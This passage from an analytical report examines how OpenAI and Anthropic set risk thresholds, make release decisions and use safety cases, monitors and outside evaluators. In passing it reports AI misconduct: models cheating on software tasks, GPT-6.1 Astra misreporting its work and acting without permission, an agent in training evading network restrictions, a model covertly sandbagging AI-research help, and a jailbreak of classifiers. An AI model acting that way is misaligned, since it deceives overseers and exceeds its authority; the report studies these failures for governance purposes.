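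The rule for Critical models is stricter. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI both writes that standard and decides whether it has met it, so it can end the halt itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the first Critical model. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review when a model moves from research to employee use and another when it moves to public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the results, which leaves open who decides when the group doesn't.

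Thresholds can also change as models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on speed. The company would consider it crossed if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing, which combines more hardware with better methods, normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in one year.

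Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady, because Anthropic expects such a trend to continue and not to accelerate. This is reasonable, but the same threshold determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when some of the company's promises to delay take effect. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The Board must approve such revisions after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a log of them, so outsiders can at least see when the threshold changes.

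### "Strong", "sufficient" and "acceptable"

None of these documents states a confidence threshold or a complete risk threshold, which would need both a severity and a likelihood. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on its likelihood. If safeguards cut the yearly chance of such harm from 2% to 0.2%, OpenAI could say it had sufficiently minimized the risk, a critic could disagree, and the framework would give no basis for deciding who was right.

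For the less advanced of its two weapons thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. "Significantly" could refer to the relative or the absolute increase. If a model raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the chance would triple but rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

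Anthropic chose the loose wording because it thinks nobody can yet say in detail which tests will reveal that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, and because it found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. Before October 2024, its policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, which lets reviewers use better evidence as it appears but also lets them be lenient.

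Anthropic asks for better evidence as the stakes rise, in line with Rudner's view. When sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, a simple argument that the system lacks the ability may be enough. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because the systems might have manipulated the evidence.

It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Its preferred solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but until that happens, the people who sign decide what counts as "strong".

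In the risk report, Anthropic must also describe the risk that remains from each danger after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model seems to add little to the risk from other companies' models. But Anthropic can do all this without numbers, and a reader can't check whether the conclusion follows if the report gives no probability of harm or value for the benefits.

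### The European acceptance step

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company decides whether a model's "systemic" risks are acceptable, a step called risk acceptance determination. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI does this. For cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, OpenAI places the model in one of three capability tiers. It considers how likely and how large the harm would be with safeguards in place, and adds "appropriate safety margins". If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

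OpenAI does not say how large the margin should be. Its only example is treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule that out. A numerical margin would be easier to check. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 70 on some test, and experience shows that testers can underestimate a model's ability by up to 10 points. The company would then treat any score of 60 or higher as crossing into the tier. It would need another margin in case safeguards work less well in use than in testing. The margin for the Sizewell B software was at least a number, so statisticians could later work out when the reasoning behind it held.

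OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. In a safety case, these conditions are called possible defeaters. For the cyber case, they might include a new method of bypassing the model's refusals, or a connection to tools that the testers did not have. If the company has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification, it reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model. This part of the European procedure is an improvement on recording only a verdict, because later staff can see when to stop treating the conclusion as settled.

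The newer OpenAI document aims to prevent incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower level of harm than the older one's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet its upper two tiers for biological weapons and for cyberattacks use almost the same wording as the older document's High and Critical tiers. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from a limit on harm, and a much lower limit would usually lead to stricter thresholds. OpenAI may have concluded that the same capabilities matter at both levels of harm, but it gives no calculation or argument for this.

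OpenAI has not defined any tiers for large-scale manipulation of people, such as election interference, and it expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. It therefore has no threshold to apply before release, and acceptance depends on how quickly it could notice and stop the harm.

### Legal responsibility and audits

OpenAI OpCo is legally responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the European Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk, but for details of how the company governs deployment, the document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. It is unclear whether the Irish board could stop a European release that the chief executive had approved.

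OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the published safety framework that the Californian law requires, and its reports on individual models serve as the law's "transparency reports". Publishing these documents makes it easier to hold the company to its commitments, but it does not mean that anyone independent has signed off on the safety case. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside experts' opinions, and the company itself assesses each year whether its framework is adequate.

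Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't cover the substance of its decisions. An auditor could find that the right people received the required report on time, even if the report was wrong about the model. The Nimrod safety case would have failed a good audit of this kind because one of its signatories had not read the reports, but such an audit would not have caught a flawed argument that everyone had read and believed.

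### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

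This clause adds decision reasoning to a system of thresholds by making the safeguards a model needs depend on what would happen without that model. The argument for it is that if attackers can already get the same help from another model, refusing them adds little protection, while strict refusals may hinder people who defend computer systems. This argument is much weaker if the other model is less capable, more expensive or unavailable to those attackers.

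The condition about overall risk is also easier for one company to meet than for several at once. Suppose a careless competitor's model creates a 2% yearly chance of a major attack, and each of five careful companies adds 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.3 with reduced ones. If one company reduces its safeguards, the total rises from about 2.5% to 2.7%, and the company might call the increase too small to matter. If all five do so, the total reaches about 3.5%, even though each company's safeguards are still better than the careless competitor's.

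OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework's duty to announce a change does not apply to this ordinary judgement. OpenAI could therefore give weight to competitors without using the clause written for that purpose.

Anthropic's approach starts from the opposite default. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. It makes firm promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models past its threshold for automated research:

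- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their efforts to reduce risk.

The situation that seems most likely falls between these, with several companies close together and at least one careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in that case, but it doesn't promise one.

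The default matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. OpenAI's stricter requirement stays in force when it is unsure what a competitor has done, while Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation. However, Anthropic has the stronger rule about who must sign. If comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also describe the competition, the benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

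### Should a company promise to stop on its own?

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies shared.

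Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the public faces the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Greenblatt makes essentially the same argument for continuing without a high-assurance safety case. Safeguards also put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a careless competitor would avoid.

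The argument depends on how others would react to a pause. In the invented example used earlier, the chance of catastrophe was 3% if the careful company continued and 4% if it stopped and a careless rival took the lead. Suppose that a pause might instead persuade governments and competitors to slow down as well, which would reduce the chance to 1%. If r is the probability that they follow, stopping is better when

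r × 1% + (1 − r) × 4% < 3%,

which means when r is above one third. Anthropic's policy considers the case in which others carry on. It does not estimate how likely a public halt by a leading developer would be to change their minds.

A promise to stop is also most useful when keeping it would hurt the company, since that is when competitors and governments can learn something from it. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule openly beforehand is more honest than breaking it later. But it also means the company withdrew the promise as the time approached when it might have mattered, and people will reasonably trust its next promise less. If the commitment had always depended on competitors' behaviour, Anthropic could have said so in the earlier policy.

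Voluntary delays continued after the promise was removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A delay of a few weeks is much easier to decide on than stopping until the company has a convincing safety case, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would stop.

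A conditional promise is defensible, because a rule that ignores competitors can sometimes increase the total risk. But Anthropic has set the condition the wrong way round. It would be safer to promise a delay unless there is clear evidence, as judged by someone outside the company, that delaying would let a less careful developer take the lead. Anthropic would then delay if the evidence about competitors were unclear.

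### Limits that apply to every developer

If every developer had to meet the same standard, there would be much less need for competitor clauses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026. On 30 November he published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams, it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would work inside the companies. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

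The power to block a model would be the largest change from current rules, because somebody who does not profit from the release could overrule the chief executive. The waiting period applies whatever the company's estimate of the risk, so the company gains nothing by being optimistic. Evaluators already inside the company could also use the time much better than outsiders starting from nothing.

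A few hours after Amodei's outline appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes its two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and these limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the evidence should focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

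OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of the N pieces that actually appear, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but companies divide text into pieces differently, so their models' scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 120. If the first has a perplexity of 10, the second has a perplexity of about 6.8, although it predicts the passage no better.

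Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. A perplexity limit would be even less closely tied to harm than the existing capability thresholds, which at least describe something dangerous a model could do.

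Both proposals ask for evidence before a developer builds the more powerful system, when nobody can test it, so the developer would have to base its argument about the next model on evidence from the current one. This is particularly difficult for monitoring, which OpenAI has found becomes harder as models become more capable. A developer could reduce the difficulty by taking smaller steps and checking its predictions after each. If it predicted that monitors would catch 95% of hidden misbehaviour in the new model and they caught 80%, it would have good reason not to rely on the same method for another step.

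Infocom notes that OpenAI does not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play. A standard that developers can revise among themselves has the same weakness as a company's own policy, because those who would benefit from a looser limit would decide whether to loosen it.

Critics want a limit that no safety case could lift. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under the break-even rule, a permanent ban makes sense if the possible loss is so large, or the evidence so certain to remain weak, that no realistic level of confidence could justify going ahead. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build such systems first. This is the same argument used for competitor clauses, applied to countries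 instead of companies, and an American law alone could not address it. OpenAI had called in September for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such a definition would let someone other than the signatory apply the terms "strong argument" and "sufficiently minimize".

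## What recorded AI release decisions show

The developers' rules leave most of the judgement to the people who apply them, so this section looks at what those people decided. Since 2025, AI developers have explained publicly why they released, restricted or withheld several models. In June 2026 the US government also forced a model off the market, then let it return.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody had confirmed

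Three times, a developer released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold:

| Model | Danger in question | What the developer concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | It could not clearly rule this out | Released the model under its "ASL-3" safeguards |
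| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Helping a novice cause severe biological harm | It had no definitive evidence of this, but it was possible | Treated the model as High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Cyberattacks | It could not rule out that the model had reached High | Treated the model as High |

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include protection against theft of the model's files and against universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

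In these decisions, neither company accepted that its model was dangerous or that it was harmless enough to release without the safeguards. Either conclusion would have been hard to defend. Deciding to use the safeguards was much easier, because unnecessary safeguards waste some computing power and annoy some users, while missing ones could contribute to many deaths. This is a simple form of decision use. The companies gave no probability that the models had crossed the thresholds, but the safeguards were worth having across a wide range of probabilities.

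A developer that applies stricter safeguards as a precaution must still conclude that the model does not need the next level up. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without deciding whether the model needed it, but had to conclude that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4. A company that treats a model as High likewise has to conclude that it is not Critical. This may be easy when the model is far below the upper threshold, but a mistake about that threshold would do more harm than one about the lower threshold.

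The label also hides how likely the danger is. Suppose that a model past the threshold would cause an expected loss of 1,000 units a year without safeguards, and that the safeguards prevent 95% of it. If there is a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss after safeguards is

0.05 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 2.5.

If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 30, twelve times as much. Both models would carry the label "treated as High", so a company deciding whether to add further safeguards would need the probability.

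Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models in general could pose a "high" cyber risk. This assumption avoids disputes over borderline test results, but gives the company less reason to find out what each model can do. Experience after release doesn't settle what a model can do either. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been capable of helping, or nobody may have tried.

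Google dealt with a similar doubt by setting an alert level below its capability threshold. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025. Google accepted that the model was still below the threshold but thought a revised version might reach it within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Such an alert gives enough warning only if the gap between it and the threshold is larger than the error in the tests plus any capability the model gains before the next test.

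### The restriction and return of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block many requests that were probably harmless. This gave it a wider safety margin against harmful requests.

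Researchers at Amazon found a way round these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

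In safety case terms, the Amazon report was a defeater, and the dispute was about which claim it defeated. It clearly refuted the subclaim that the safeguards blocked requests of this kind. Anthropic argued that a more important claim still held, that Fable 5 gave attackers no dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

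These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence that the technique was not dangerous, because the model behind Fable 5 is far better at cyberattacks than the models in the comparison. A government official could reasonably have worried that the same technique would work on a harder request. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of the model's unique abilities and that it was narrow, unlike a universal jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

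Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting through at least once. The figure is therefore reassuring mainly because Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also covers only one technique.

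The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, or roughly 200 harmless requests for each malicious one. That may be worthwhile if a successful attack would do great harm, but deciding this takes a judgement about values as well as evidence, and the answer depends on how common malicious requests are, which is an invented figure here.

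The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Of these decisions, this one comes closest to a regulator's sign-off. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, describes these as conditions of the model's return.

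None of these conditions sets a risk threshold for the model. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards already fit that description, outsiders cannot tell how much improvement officials required before approving the model.

### The missing public standard

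Before the clearance, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, made this complaint in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, where he stressed that he was not giving OpenAI's views. He argued that officials had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials. Without a standard, he thought, they would refuse every request for a general release. He also worried that the government might keep secret any standard it wrote, because the testing programme behind it was classified.

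Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, described a licensing regime with opaque rules that officials seemed to be making up as they went along. He reported that the government was working with leading companies on voluntary cybersecurity standards. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

Safety cases normally start from the presumption that a system is unsafe, but the developer needs to know what it has to show. Otherwise it may make expensive and nearly useless changes, as Fingleton found in the British nuclear industry. An AI company might block thousands of harmless requests in the hope of satisfying an official and still not know whether it had done enough.

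Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Ball argues that developers recover a large share of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also thinks that companies can improve safeguards only by seeing how large numbers of people use a model, so a ban prevents them from learning some of what might justify lifting it. That argument supports a limited release over a ban, as long as the company can withdraw the model quickly.

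Anthropic proposed to grade each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain it.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. A shared scale would have let the government say whether it disputed those scores or thought that even a low score justified a ban. But Anthropic's proposal does not set a threshold score for stopping a release. Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that had access to Mythos, all of which have an interest in where that threshold is set.

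The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first gave to a small group of partners on 26 June. OpenAI called this a short-term step and did not want it to become standard. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misbehaviour, but warned that later models might hide it better. A verdict of only "approved" or "rejected" would omit both the reassurance and the warning, which a decision-maker would need to know.

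### One model restricted, another withheld

OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI then applied its strictest security rules to all work on the model without waiting for proof, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many training runs and tests stayed paused until they met those rules. For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, on its latest models intended for release.

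OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Expected-utility reasoning supports this kind of delay, because the company planned to learn something before it chose. OpenAI admitted that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

The same approach applies to alarms during training. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

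OpenAI had classified the model as Critical by the time of its September release as GPT-6 Astra. The classification led OpenAI to restrict the model rather than withhold it. OpenAI offers the model's strongest cyber abilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and Jain described "a trade off" between avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult and staying within scope.

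According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the commentator thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

A bar and a trade-off can lead to different decisions. Suppose that, in every 1,000 tasks, the new model finishes 40 more than the old one but exceeds its authority 10 more times. A company that only weighs benefits against harms should release the new model if exceeding its authority does, on average, less than four times as much harm as finishing a task does good. Sending an unnecessary email might pass that test, but deleting a customer's records would not. If the company instead sets a bar for exceeding authority and the model doesn't meet it, the 40 extra tasks can't justify releasing it.

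Jain's two remarks are compatible if the trade-off explains why the model was hard to train and the bar explains why OpenAI did not release it. The company might instead have weighed the trade-off first and then described the outcome as a bar. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing how high the bar was and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. The bar may have been the previous model's performance. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the previous one would prevent standards from slipping gradually, but it would not show that the previous model was safe enough.

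OpenAI released a model it classed as Critical and withheld a successor for overstepping its instructions. These decisions are compatible because the danger of cyberattack depends largely on who is using the model, so the company can reduce it by vetting users and blocking requests. A model that misleads its users and exceeds its authority can cause trouble for anyone. Vetting would limit the number of people affected but would not correct the behaviour.

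The refusal is only modest evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable release for safety. According to thezvi, Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons therefore both favored withholding the model. OpenAI also didn't abandon it, and hoped to train the same base model further for use in later products. Refusing to release a model that customers badly wanted but whose safety case was weak would be stronger evidence.

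The commentator also suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its next large models, since its Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear lead. That would be a small version of the coordination that both companies say they want. One company's refusal to release a model can therefore have value beyond that model, if it makes it easier for a competitor to be cautious.

### Safety cases before and during training

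Most of these decisions concerned finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Incidents in which models escaped their test environments had shown that a model could do harm before release.

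OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. For now, its guidelines mostly list good practices. The Indian Express reports that these include reviewing training data for tasks that reward cheating, keeping records that an agent cannot alter, and using monitors that can pause a run automatically. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set the levels of this recognition that would block further progress.

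A list of practices is closer to aviation's assurance levels than to a safety case. The developer would still need to argue that the practices together make the run safe enough. For example, monitoring and secure records help only if the monitor detects the relevant behaviour. The argument would need a top claim, such as "continuing this run to the next checkpoint poses no unacceptable risk", and someone would have to renew the argument as the model improved.

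According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines would make the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist responsible for approval, and would have staff record dissent and consider in advance how the run might go wrong. Thezvi would prefer more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff, and objects that OpenAI does not count an attempted breach as an incident if something stops it. That objection is sensible because near misses are often the only evidence about rare accidents. Challenger's managers had seen several near misses before the shuttle's last flight.

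OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but its November account of managing frontier risk follows a model through three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes them in detail:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no internet access | Containment and monitoring |
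| Employee use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

The safety case must rest on a different subclaim at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so its argument depends on containment. Once employees can use the model for ordinary work, the argument can no longer rely on containment, and OpenAI needs evidence that the model behaves well without it. It therefore tests for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would act.

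Employees then use the model for real tasks before the public has access. This gives the company valuable evidence, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but it also exposes the company's own systems to the model. OpenAI calls moving a model out of isolation a major change in risk.

If the evidence at any stage falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. It has also built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must first decide to give that order. In September, an agent in training got past network restrictions. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. That was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alarms, though this may not have been one of them.

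OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same account, says the company expects safety cases to slow its releases but give it more confidence in going ahead. OpenAI has not shown how much confidence it needs before a model moves to the next stage.

### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, five months after the model's release. It concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

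METR thus judged the conclusion and the argument separately, as a reviewer should. But readers can easily agree that a risk is "very low" while disagreeing about its probability. One could take the words to mean one in 1,000 and another one in 100,000, and if the stakes were high enough, they would make different decisions.

Anthropic now issues regular risk reports under its policy. It says the reports will describe how it checks a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The checks are meant to catch serious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect. Using Claude makes a large review practical, but the evidence then depends partly on the system under review.

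Publication can expose a poor decision. The system card that Anthropic released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes their testing and safeguards, disclosed that the models would, without telling users, give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier AI. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible and said that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden restriction could also have misled outside testers measuring how well the public model did AI research, who might have got a low score without knowing that the safeguards, not the model's ability, had caused it.

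In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

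Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims support one another, so they should not be combined as if they were independent. Doubt about the last claim should reduce confidence in the one before it, because if monitors could not detect a model's hidden reasoning, a company that recorded no attempts during internal use might have missed them.

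Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it, but it may report a refusal to confirm. These terms let readers see where evidence is missing, which ordinary redactions often hide.

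The commentator welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors evaluate OpenAI's claims but do not decide what it may train or release. Their reports could still change a decision if OpenAI receives them before making it, unlike a review that a company commissions after the model is in use.

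### What the public record leaves out

Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which test results to publish and how to describe them, and readers rarely learn how confident the decision-makers were or which options they rejected. In the remarks CBS News reported, Jain did not say who had decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't hold the right person responsible, or check whether they considered a limited release, without knowing both who decided and why.

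Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about failures. Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company make an incident public. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, although the incident might reflect badly on releases the group advises on. Legal cases may reveal more. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A court could test that allegation against internal documents.

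Safety case drafts that never led to a public decision are harder to find. A company might write a safety case, find a serious flaw and quietly cancel the model, which would be an example of the method working. It might also rewrite a weak case until someone approved it, and the published version could look the same as one that passed at the first attempt. GPT-6.1 Astra is unusual because OpenAI announced that the model had failed.

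There are also too few decisions to estimate how often developers get them wrong. Suppose ten models had been released under these procedures and none had led to a disaster. If a quarter of such approvals led to disaster, the chance of seeing none in ten would still be 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, so the record could not confidently rule out even a 25% error rate. At much lower error rates, which would still be unacceptable for catastrophic risks, ten approvals would usually produce no disasters.
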